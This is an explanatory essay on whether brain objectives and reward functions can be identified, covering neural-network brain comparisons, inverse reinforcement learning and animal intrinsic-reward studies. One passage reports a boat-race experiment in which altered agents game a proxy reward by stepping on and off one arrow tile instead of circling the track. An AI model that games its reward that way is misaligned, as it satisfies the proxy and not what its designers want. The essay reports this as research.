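Supervised and contrastive learning don't tie in mice. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) reports that contrastive objectives matched the mouse visual cortex much better than supervised or other self-supervised objectives. The best model also had fewer layers and received blurrier images than models of the primate visual system. The paper attributes the match to contrastive learning building a general-purpose representation, which would suit an animal that has to use a small visual system for many things.

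Results differ again in the dorsal visual stream, which processes motion. Patrick Mineault and colleagues trained a network called DorsalNet to infer a camera's motion from simulated drone footage. It predicted the responses of neurons in the dorsal stream better than any earlier model. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* (2023) reports still better predictions from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. This network was trained without any information about the true motion. Reconstruction had been one of the less successful objectives in the ventral stream. The two motion models also differed in architecture and training data, so the objective may not account for all of the improvement.

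Even neighbouring areas may require different objectives. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) compared networks trained on many tasks. For most tasks, the layer that matched V4 came after the layer that matched V1, just as V4 comes after V1 in the brain. For networks trained to find edges or solve jigsaws, the same layer matched both areas.

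### What the method can recover

At best, this method yields a loss for building representations, such as one for keeping different views apart or predicting what will move. Such a loss doesn't rank outcomes in the world, so it is not yet a goal. A network that predicts the next frame of a video has the same loss for a birthday party and a house fire if it predicts both equally well. To act to put out the fire, a system also needs a rule for ranking possible futures and a way of choosing actions. Experiments in which a monkey just views images on a screen are unlikely to reveal that rule.

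Researchers have also used task-optimised networks to study hearing, language, smell, movement, navigation and decision-making. But Mineault and colleagues report that areas outside the sensory and motor systems remain difficult to study this way, partly because good artificial models don't exist for some of the tasks these areas perform. Feather and colleagues report that even the best models predict neural activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys far less well than another monkey's brain does.

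## Can comparisons with neural data tell one objective from another?

An objective is identifiable if the available data could in principle be used to distinguish it from the other candidates. Here the data are recordings from a brain area, and the candidates are objectives such as naming objects or matching different views of a photograph. Researchers score an objective indirectly, by measuring how well a network trained on it matches the brain, which creates two problems. Different objectives may produce networks that match the brain equally well, as Konkle and Alvarez found with category labels and contrastive learning. A single objective may also produce many different networks, some of which match the brain better than others, so a high score may reflect the particular network that training produced.

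### Six years of flat scores

Brain-Score is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings. If researchers could use these scores to find the brain's objectives, newer networks should gradually score higher. Mineault and colleagues checked this for nine sets of recordings: one from V1, one from V2, three from V4 and four from IT. The scores had stayed roughly flat for about six years. The leaderboard doesn't list submission dates, so they used the order of submission, which makes the timing approximate but is very unlikely to hide a steady improvement.

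They suggest three explanations:

- The networks are too similar. Engineers built most of them for practical purposes, and they may have converged on much the same representations.
- The scores don't discriminate well between networks that do differ.
- The scores are noisy. Seemingly harmless changes to the evaluation can reorder the ranking.

The best networks already predict some IT recordings almost as well as another monkey's brain does, which may explain why they have improved little on those datasets. But if networks with several different objectives all approach that level, their scores don't help identify the brain's objective.

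### Different objectives, similar scores

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, made controlled comparisons among 224 vision models to isolate the effects of particular design choices. Many of the models predicted brain activity about equally well, even though their internal representations differed. Conwell and colleagues suspect the standard methods of linking models to brains are too flexible, because a weighted sum of thousands of units can extract similar predictions from quite different networks. Mineault and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that fine distinctions between loss functions are hard to draw. Yerxa and colleagues avoided real videos partly because changing the training images can also confound comparisons between models.

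*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) gives a likely reason for the similar scores. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of activity, from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were the ones that very different networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If Chen and Bonner are right, the scores mostly reflect what networks learn whatever their objective, and those shared features can't help us choose between objectives.

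The same problem arises in language. Many language models learn by predicting the next word, and their internal activity predicts people's brain responses to speech very well. Some researchers infer that the brain has the same objective. For example, *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* suggests that learning to predict words is enough for a model to converge on brain-like computations.

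Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, challenged this inference with brain scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They tried to predict the scans from 97 representations taken from language models, translation models and other language-processing systems. Representations that contained more information about the next word also predicted the scans better, with a correlation of 0.847. But how well a representation predicted the scans also had a correlation of 0.780 with how well it predicted the internal activity of an English-to-German translation model. The listeners' brains were presumably not translating the podcasts into German, since none of the five people spoke it fluently.

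Antonello and Huth think the successful representations simply contain many kinds of useful information about language. They measured this generality by how well each representation could predict all the others, and found a correlation of 0.864 between generality and the brain scores. That isn't significantly higher than the correlation for next-word prediction, so generality isn't established as the cause either.

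Antonello and Huth showed that a correlation that seems to support one objective can support a ridiculous one nearly as strongly. They didn't train two otherwise identical networks on next-word prediction and translation, so Mineault and colleagues overstate the finding when they describe it as showing that the two are equally good objectives for predicting the brain. Mineault and colleagues also describe the translation as German to English, when it was English to German.

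They also compared the layers of GPT-2, an early language model. Its last layer contains the most information about the next word, but layers 60–80% of the way through predicted brain activity best. In the smaller of two versions, the last layer explained no brain activity that the ninth of the twelve layers didn't already explain. If the brain represented its predictions of the next word, we would expect the last layer to explain something more in some part of the brain, although brain scans may be too coarse to detect it.

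Another argument for prediction relies on timing. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports that brain activity shows signs of upcoming words before people hear them. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses newer work by Schönmann and colleagues that offers another explanation. Words depend on the words before them, so a brain responding to "salt and" carries some information about "pepper", whether or not it has predicted anything.

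### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows the right answer for a real brain, so it is hard to tell when these methods go wrong. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) therefore tested them on an artificial "target" network whose design they knew. They compared its activity with that of six candidate networks and checked whether the right candidate matched it best.

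The candidates included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image; a transformer, which learns how much each part of an image should influence the others; and CORnet-S, which has recurrent (feedback) connections. In nearly every case, the correct candidate had the same architecture and training data as the target but started from different random connection strengths. Han and colleagues showed the networks 3,200 images of objects and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. These conditions were much easier than those in real neuroscience because the recordings had no noise and the candidates always included a correct one.

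Linear regression ranked the right candidate first for most layers, but for several layers of three of the targets it ranked a wrong one first. When the target was ResNet18, for example, it sometimes ranked CORnet-S first. A neuroscientist with this result would have concluded that the "brain" had recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks. A method closely related to representational similarity analysis always ranked the right candidate first, although some wrong ones came close.

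Han and colleagues summarise how well a score picks out the right candidate with an identifiability index:

index = (score of the right candidate − average score of the wrong ones) / (score of the right candidate + average score of the wrong ones)

The index is zero if the right candidate does no better than the average wrong one. Suppose the right candidate scores 0.80 and the five wrong ones score 0.85, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60. The wrong ones average 0.65, so the index is 0.15/1.45, or about 0.10, even though a wrong candidate scored highest. The index is useful for comparing experimental conditions, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that the right candidate came first.

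Identification improved with more realistic images, in deeper layers, and when Han and colleagues recorded every unit in the target. It got worse when they left out the target's exact architecture and tested whether the scores could at least identify the right family, comparing 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. The two families' scores overlapped heavily, and for many layers they did not differ significantly.

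They also found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from real monkeys about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. So a model that is certainly wrong about many details of the brain already scores about as well as a correct model would, and we may learn little more from this kind of score.

These experiments varied architecture, and all the networks had learned from the same labelled photographs, so the results don't show how often the scores would pick the wrong objective. But a researcher trying to identify the brain's objective doesn't know its architecture either, and could mistake a mismatch in one for a mismatch in the other.

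### Changing the score but not the outputs

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, showed how much a single network's score can change while it keeps doing almost exactly the same thing. Their method relies on the fact that a large network has many combinations of connection strengths that produce nearly the same outputs. To stay among these, they use the loss

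L = ½ × average of ‖new output − original output‖²

over a set of images. L starts at zero and rises if the network's outputs change. The method then works as follows:

1. Use the curvature of L to find changes to the connections that barely affect the outputs.
2. Make a small change of this kind that also raises (or lowers) the match with the brain.
3. Correct any drift in the outputs by taking a few steps that reduce L.
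4. Repeat, recalculating the curvature as necessary.

Huang and colleagues applied this to the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, using recordings from 168 sites in macaque IT. They adjusted one copy to match the brain better and another to match it worse. The copies scored 0.719 and 0.618, although each still gave the original network's top answer on at least 94% of images. They did the same with a smaller network that had scored worst among the models they compared.

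| What differed | Difference in IT score |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the top network, on the images and sites used for steering | 0.101 |
| The same two copies, on new images and new sites | 0.039 |
| Two copies of the smaller network, on new images | 0.081 |
| Seven different architectures | 0.074 |

Steering one network could therefore change its score by more than switching architectures. The top network's change fell to 0.039 on new images and sites, so much of it was specific to the data Huang and colleagues had used for steering. Even so, 0.039 is about half the spread between architectures, and the objective, the training data and nearly all the network's answers had stayed the same. If the scores of two networks trained on different objectives differ by only a few hundredths, the objective may not be the reason.

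In another experiment, they altered a network to make its internal activity as different as possible from the original. The connection strengths changed by only 1.3% overall, and accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point. But the activity of every other trained network they tried, and even of an untrained one, was more like the original than the altered network's was. Damage can't explain this, because random changes that reduced accuracy by as much left the network's activity almost the same.

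### The same reward, different behaviour

Huang and colleagues also tried their method on agents that learn from rewards. In the boat race, a simple test from AI safety research, an agent is supposed to travel clockwise round a small track. It gains 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow tiles in the right direction and loses 1 point for every move. The reward is only a proxy for progress round the track, which is what the designers want.

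A lap takes eight moves and crosses all four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. An agent can also earn 4 in eight moves without completing a lap, by stepping back and forth across the edge of a single arrow tile and entering it four times.

Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on true progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then altered each agent to behave as differently as possible while earning about the same proxy reward. Three of the ten stopped making progress and stepped on and off one arrow.

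Ordinary training on true progress hadn't produced this behaviour, so the result doesn't show that well-behaved agents tend to drift into it. But agents trained on the proxy alone learn it without help. A researcher who recovered a brain's reward function and confirmed that an AI received plenty of that reward would still not know whether the AI behaved like the animal. Inferring rewards from behaviour has the converse problem, because many different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

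The difference between two objectives can matter even to a developer who only wants brain-like perception. Either objective will do if both lead to the same representation, but experimenters can only show that two networks match under the conditions they test. Developers would borrow the brain's objectives to get systems that stay reliable in other conditions. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained an agent to follow an odour to its source, then altered it while preserving its reward. The two versions did about equally well in normal conditions, but when the odour was sparse or the wind was noisy, the original failed every time, while the altered version sometimes succeeded.

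### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins took a more optimistic view in 2024, when they proposed the contravariance principle. Under this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, and the more any two solutions will resemble each other. For example, far fewer networks could recognise thousands of kinds of object from any angle than could tell a red square from a green one. If brains and artificial networks face similarly hard tasks, their resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

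Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved versions of this for common types of artificial network. One theorem assumes two networks that solve the same task and whose activity matches, up to a linear map, in two neighbouring layers. Many artificial units stay at zero until their input crosses a threshold, which puts a kink in their response. A linear map can usually blend units together, so that individual units need not match, but it can't remove the kink. So if the task makes use of a unit's kink, the other network must have a unit with a matching one.

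The theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of a layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of these threshold-like units that the layer needs to solve the task to a given accuracy. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task needs at least 700 of them, at least 70% have a counterpart. Harder tasks raise m and therefore raise the guaranteed share.

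A further theorem shows that if two networks match at their last layer and have no redundant units, every earlier layer must match too. Exceptions exist, but randomly chosen connection strengths would have zero probability of producing one.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the resemblance between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable if two assumptions hold. Both the brain and the network must be minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, and learning must not favour the rare exceptions. They acknowledge that nobody has established either assumption. They speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because these use less energy, but brains may also benefit from spare neurons that protect against damage and noise.

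Huang and colleagues' results don't contradict the theorems, because the networks they altered may well have had redundant units. Some of their results even fit the principle. When they trained networks to distinguish more categories, the outputs became more sensitive to changes in the connections, and fewer of those changes left the outputs unchanged. But even in their smallest network on the hardest task, the connections could still change in many ways without affecting the outputs.

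A defender of the principle can also reply that ordinary training doesn't produce such contrived networks. Independently trained networks resemble one another more than Huang and colleagues' altered networks resemble the originals. This is a good reason not to treat the full range of 0.101 as the margin of error in an ordinary comparison. But Huang and colleagues suggest that trained networks may resemble one another because standard training methods favour a narrow subset of the possible solutions, not because the task demands it. If so, a brain with a different learning rule might reach a different solution even with the same objective.

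For identifying objectives, though, the principle has a more basic limitation. It implies that two solutions to the same hard task will be alike, but identifying the brain's objective also requires solutions to different tasks to be detectably different. Yamins and Nayebi do expect networks trained on different tasks to resemble each other less, but Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions suggest that the resemblance is still strong enough to dominate the scores. Two losses can also amount to nearly the same task. Learning to match views of the same dog and learning to name dogs both require a network to ignore changes of angle and lighting, so the principle would lead us to expect similar networks from both. That similarity is useful for building brain-like vision, but it makes it harder to tell which loss the brain uses.

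### Better tests

One remedy is to choose images on which the candidates disagree. If two networks predict nearly the same response to most photographs, experimenters can search for an image where one predicts a strong response and the other a weak one, and show it to the animal. Mineault and colleagues recommend such stimuli, along with experiments that choose each new image based on the responses so far. Han and colleagues' results suggest starting from natural images, since images of texture and noise gave the lowest identifiability, even for early layers. This approach can quickly rule out a particular network, but to rule out an objective, researchers would have to show that other networks trained on it also fail.

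Researchers can also make the fitted map less flexible. Yerxa and colleagues limited each neuron's map to between 5 and 1,000 of the network's units. In V1, an untrained network came close to a label-trained network only when the map could use hundreds of units. With fewer, the benefit of training was much clearer. Other researchers could easily adopt this method now. But so far it has mainly helped to separate trained networks from untrained ones, which is easier than separating two sensible objectives.

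Feather and colleagues propose a stricter benchmark, the NeuroAI Turing Test. Researchers measure how much brain activity differs between each pair of animals, and how much the model's activity differs from each animal's. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets of measurements. A model of a whole organism would also have to match the organism's behaviour.

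Unlike a leaderboard, the test gives researchers a clear standard for when a model is good enough. But a model can pass because the experiment was too small to detect a difference, and many monkey experiments involve only two or three animals. Models trained on different objectives could also all pass. Since networks already come close to passing on a classic IT dataset, Feather and colleagues recommend using other datasets.

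Better measurements won't help if the right objective isn't among the candidates. Mineault and colleagues therefore want researchers to search far more combinations of architecture, loss and training data, including biologically inspired losses that engineers rarely use. Yamins and Nayebi recommend harder and more natural tasks, which leave less room for solutions unlike the brain's. Both suggestions seem sensible, but a wider search may also find more objectives that fit the neural data equally well.

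Brain–computer interfaces could provide a more direct check. A computer converts the activity of selected neurons into the movement of a cursor, and an animal learns to control the cursor by changing that activity. The experimenters choose the conversion rule and the target, so they know what the animal has to achieve. They could then repeat Han and colleagues' test with a living brain instead of an artificial one, training networks on this objective and on several others to see whether the network with the right objective best predicts how the animal's neural activity changes.

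If the method picked the wrong objective even here, there would be little reason to trust it elsewhere. Picking the right one would still leave some doubt, because experimenters control what earns the animal a reward but not the internal error signals its brain learns from. A monkey may also learn to move a cursor for juice through very different mechanisms from those that shaped its visual cortex.

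## Can a reward function be recovered from behaviour?

An animal's choices should reveal something about what it wants. If a mouse keeps returning to a water spout, it presumably finds water rewarding. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this inference systematic by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and one use they had in mind was finding the reward that a natural system optimises.

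Behaviour never identifies a single reward function. If every outcome earns zero, no action is better than any other, so a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an animal does. Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the zero reward, but there is no reason to think evolution selected rewards by the same criterion.

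### Different rewards, same choices

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described a subtler ambiguity in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any number for each state s and call it the state's potential, Φ(s). Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. This change, potential-based shaping, never alters which behaviour is best.

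Suppose the thirsty woman is choosing between the lukewarm water at her desk and the cold water in the kitchen. Her discount factor γ is 0.9. The task ends when she drinks, and the potential is 0 after that. We give the desk a potential of 8.1, the corridor 9 and the kitchen 10.

| What she does | Original reward | Amount added | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks lukewarm water at the desk | 5 | 0 − 8.1 | −3.1 |
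| Walks from the desk to the corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 | 0 |
| Walks from the corridor to the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 | 0 |
| Drinks cold water in the kitchen | 10 | 0 − 10 | 0 |

When she is at the desk, fetching cold water is worth 8.1 and drinking the lukewarm water is worth 5 under the original rewards. Under the new rewards, they are worth 0 and −3.1. Fetching cold water is worth 3.1 more in both cases, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys cold water or just dislikes lukewarm water.

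The proof adds up the extra terms along any route. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step's addition is discounted by γ because it comes later, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way until only −Φ(s₀) is left. (In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final term towards zero.) This amount depends only on where the learner starts, so every plan loses the same amount, 8.1 in the example, and their ranking stays the same.

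Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, can alter the best behaviour in some environment. For example, with a plain bonus of 5 for entering the corridor, the woman would do best to pace between the desk and the corridor forever, which is worth about 26. They traced some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses like this.

Watching an animal learn may not reveal its reward function either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards whose initial estimates already include the potential. For many ways of choosing actions, nobody could tell the two apart from their behaviour. For example, a newborn animal that approaches its mother might find getting closer to her rewarding, or it might be born expecting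 rewards near her.

### Changing the environment or the discount factor

This ambiguity wouldn't matter if an AI had the woman's discount factor and lived in her world. But if developers gave the rewards in the table to a less patient AI, with a γ of 0.6, it would drink the lukewarm water under the original rewards and still go to the kitchen under the new ones. The two sets of rewards would also lead to different behaviour if someone locked the kitchen door. The AI would settle for lukewarm water under the original rewards, but under the new ones it would keep trying the door forever if trying it still earned 0.

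Differences like these can also help researchers find the right reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They studied agents that usually choose the best action and choose the others less often the worse they are. Such an agent is more informative than one that always chooses the best action, because how often it chooses each action indicates how strongly it prefers one to another.

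A single environment is still not enough, even for an observer who knows the exact probability of every action. The observer can pick any value function V and find a reward that fits:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here f(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses that action, λ sets how random its choices are, and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the state that follows. With three states and two actions in each, the observer must find six rewards, but the behaviour supplies only three independent numbers because the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves the observer free to choose the values of the three states.

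Cao and colleagues then proved that a second set of observations can determine the reward function up to an added constant. This works if the same reward drives the agent in two environments, or with two discount factors, and the two cases differ enough, which roughly means that the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects. If the cases are too similar, small errors in estimating the probabilities can become large errors in the inferred reward.

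Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that if an observer could put the agent in any environment, the number of environments needed to recover its reward function would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states.

These results are encouraging but hard to apply to animals. Experimenters can rearrange a maze, but they can't easily set a mouse's discount factor. The reward also has to stay the same in both environments, but a mouse that searches longer for water gets thirstier, which makes the water more rewarding. Discounting is a further difficulty. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier work on identifiability, including Cao and colleagues' theorem, assumes that each extra step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion.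 People, however, often discount more steeply over short delays than long ones.

### Wants and mistakes

All of this assumes the observer knows how the agent turns its wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. If the woman drinks the lukewarm water, she may prefer it, or she may have forgotten about the fridge. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

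For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, so behaviour alone rules out no reward at all. It is compatible with all of these explanations:

- The woman wants nothing, and her planner would produce the same actions whatever her rewards were.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she chooses perfectly.
- At every moment she wants to do anything else, and she always makes the worst choice.
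- She wants the opposite of whatever we would sensibly say she wants, and she pursues it backwards.

Scientists usually reject such explanations in favour of simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running a planner on a reward produces the behaviour, so a program for the planner and reward can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a few lines to that shortest program is enough to generate any of the first three explanations, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell what someone wants from what they most want to avoid.

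A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this only informally, but the problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on it. An AI that acted on the opposite reward would work against the person it was meant to help.

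### Narrowing the answer

Observing a person in more environments doesn't solve this problem by itself, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Cao and colleagues could recover a reward from two environments because they had fixed the planner in advance.

One reply is to make assumptions about human error. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rewards and planning that they can't have learned from observation alone. They hope researchers can find a small set of these assumptions that is enough to recover a reward function from behaviour. Owain Evans and colleagues had already built models that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

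Modelling people's errors helps only if the model is roughly right. Collins's experiments suggest that people strengthen habits by repeating actions, even wrong ones. A method that ignored this would count habitual actions as preferred ones, and more data would reduce its uncertainty without making it more accurate.

The other reply is to use data from inside the brain. In Cao and colleagues' formula, only the value function is unknown, so an experimenter who could measure it could calculate the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives a general account of how different data sources can remove different ambiguities. Dopamine may be such a source, since it seems to carry prediction errors, which depend on both rewards and values.

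Brain data could also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because their proof treats a person as a rule for turning situations into actions, with no internal structure. If a particular circuit supplies the signal that other circuits learn from, experimenters can alter the signal and see whether learning changes. This makes it easier to find the brain's reward function than to find what a person really wants. For example, researchers could use brain data to find out whether a smoker's brain rewards cigarettes, but whether the craving is a genuine preference or a mistake depends partly on values.

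### Rewards inferred from mice

Many studies assume that an animal's reward stays the same, which poorly describes a mouse that drinks until it is no longer thirsty and then returns to its nest. Newer methods allow the reward to change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) cites a method for animals that lets the reward switch and depend on the animal's history.

*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) models the reward as a weighted sum of features of the animal's state and action, with weights that change over time. In a maze, for example, the weight on reaching water might fall after the mouse drinks, while the weight on going home rises. The researchers first tested the method on simulated tasks with known rewards, including a grid world with several tasks, and then on mice in a maze and mice moving freely. They inspected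 the inferred rewards only in tasks with discrete states, because the calculation is impractical for continuous movement.

A changing reward is more realistic, but it makes the ambiguity worse. If the weights can change freely at every moment, some set of weights will explain almost any sequence of actions. Simulations can show that the method works when an agent plans as the method assumes, but nobody knows the true reward for real mice, so the method's answer can't be checked against it.

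*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the behaviour of mice exploring an arena without any explicit reward, then compared them with measurements of the mice's dopamine. The behaviour came from depth-camera recordings divided into short units such as grooming and sniffing. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine fluctuation. This is better evidence for the inferred rewards than a good fit to the behaviour, since the method hadn't used the dopamine data. But a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variance, and other rewards might correlate just as well. Even the true reward might not match the dopamine data perfectly if dopamine carries prediction errors.

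### A virtual zebrafish

Researchers can also work forwards from candidate rewards, by training artificial animals on each one and checking which reward makes them behave like the real animal. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, a study from Aran Nayebi's group at Carnegie Mellon University. They tested intrinsic rewards, which an agent generates for itself without an external task. Curiosity is the usual example.

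The real data came from larval zebrafish, which are transparent enough for researchers to record almost the whole brain at once. Experimenters held each fish's head still and moved stripes past it to create the illusion of drifting backwards. When they stopped the fish's swimming from affecting the stripes, it struggled for a while, gave up, and later tried again. Yu Mu and colleagues had previously traced the giving up to a circuit. Some neurons signal that swimming has failed, and astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, accumulate these signals until they trigger other neurons that suppress swimming.

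The virtual fish had a jointed body, low-resolution vision and a recurrent network, and learned in a simulation of the same set-up. Keller and colleagues compared four existing intrinsic rewards with a new one:

| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| ICM | Events the agent fails to predict |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar states |
| Disagreement | Events about which several predictive models disagree |
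| γ-Progress | Improvement in the agent's predictions |
| 3M-Progress (new) | Changes in how far current experience departs from what the agent learned in a natural environment |

3M-Progress uses two predictive models. One learns while the fish swims freely and then stops learning, while the other keeps learning in the experiment. The reward is |ε̂ₜ − εₜ|, where εₜ is the mismatch between their predictions at time t and ε̂ₜ is a running average of that mismatch.

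When the virtual fish swims, the old model predicts that the stripes will respond and the new one doesn't, so the mismatch is high. When it rests, the models make the same prediction. Suppose the running average of the mismatch is 2. Swimming with a mismatch of 5 gives a reward of 3, and resting with a mismatch of 0 gives a reward of 2. If the fish keeps doing either, the average moves towards the current mismatch and the reward shrinks, so the fish gets the most reward by alternating. All the experiments also included a penalty for effort.

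After about 10 million simulation steps, the simulated fish trained on 3M-Progress switched steadily between swimming and resting, as real fish do. Those trained on the other four rewards ended up either always active or always passive. To compare brain activity, Keller and colleagues matched each recorded cell with the single most similar unit in the network. 3M-Progress captured nearly all of the explainable variance around the switch to passivity. ICM captured about 60%, according to *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (Hadi, 2026), a write-up of a seminar Keller gave.

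Keller pointed out at the seminar that the 60% brain score alone could have made ICM look like a decent model, even though it produced the wrong behaviour. Hadi observed that two patterns of activity account for nearly all the variance in the fish's brain during this behaviour, so many different computations could produce similar activity. Keller expected lower scores in more complex animals, but thought the best reward would still score highest.

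This is good evidence against the four rivals, at least in the form Keller and colleagues used, but much weaker evidence that zebrafish are rewarded by 3M-Progress. The training used no recordings from real fish, but Keller and colleagues designed the reward with the behaviour and Mu's circuit in mind. They equate the mismatch with the neurons that signal failure, and the running average with the astrocytes. We should expect a reward built this way to match the circuit better than general-purpose curiosity does. They also arranged the earlier free-swimming task so that the fish would experience both swimming and resting.

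The real fish may not learn this behaviour from a reward. Hadi mentions evidence that much of the zebrafish's motor behaviour is genetically determined, in which case giving up could be an evolved response. Keller and colleagues tested a simple controller, based on Mu's account, that stops swimming once enough failures accumulate and needs no reward. It matched the brain less well than 3M-Progress, but it also had far fewer variables to match against the recorded cells. A stronger test would alter the supposed reward signal in real fish and check whether they learn to behave differently.

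### A different reward in flies

The same group then applied the approach to fruit flies in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026). They trained virtual flies on 20 intrinsic rewards and compared them with nine real flies that had walked on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one region of the real flies' brains weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

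Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or only turned one way. The researchers preferred DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") among the rest. It trains one network to follow many strategies, and rewards it when a second network can identify from the fly's sensations which strategy the first network is following. It also rewards varied actions within each strategy.

The table shows how accurately Kutscher and colleagues could predict the direction of a turn from what happened 8 to 15 seconds earlier. Never Give Up is a curiosity reward.

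| | From internal activity | From movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Kutscher and colleagues prefer DIAYN partly because the ratio of the first figure to the second is 1.10 for both DIAYN and the real flies, but 0.99 for Never Give Up. However, Never Give Up is closer to the real flies in both columns, so which one matches the flies better depends on whether one compares the ratios or the figures themselves.

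Other tests favour DIAYN more clearly. Some real flies mostly turn left and others mostly turn right, and networks trained with DIAYN covered more of this variation than those trained with the other rewards. Their internal activity was also related to speed and turning much as real flies' brain activity is. Even some untrained networks matched the flies' average turning bias, so average behaviour couldn't have shown which reward fits best.

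Even if DIAYN is the right description, it may not correspond to anything that an individual fly finds rewarding. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed strategy, and that evolution favours a population whose strategies differ. A fly that follows only one strategy would have little use for a signal that distinguishes that strategy from the others. DIAYN would then describe what natural selection favours, and researchers who searched the fly's brain for a matching reward signal might find nothing.

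## Do dopamine signals show what the brain rewards?

Dopamine recordings might help researchers narrow down the rewards that behaviour alone can't identify. Midbrain neurons release dopamine into the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes how a burst of dopamine after an unexpected reward strengthens the connections that were active just beforehand. But if these neurons signal reward prediction errors, their activity can differ greatly from the reward itself.

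### A bell, a delay and some juice

When a learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, its reward prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the learner's value function and γ is its discount factor.

The classic evidence comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings in monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once an animal learns that a cue predicts the reward, the burst moves to the cue, as *Monoaminergic Modulation of Learning and Cognitive Function in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes. If the expected reward doesn't come, the neurons fire less than usual. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that δ behaves the same way.

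Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times. It stops, a short silence follows, and then the animal gets juice worth 10. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the value of waiting for the next bell is about 0 because the wait is long.

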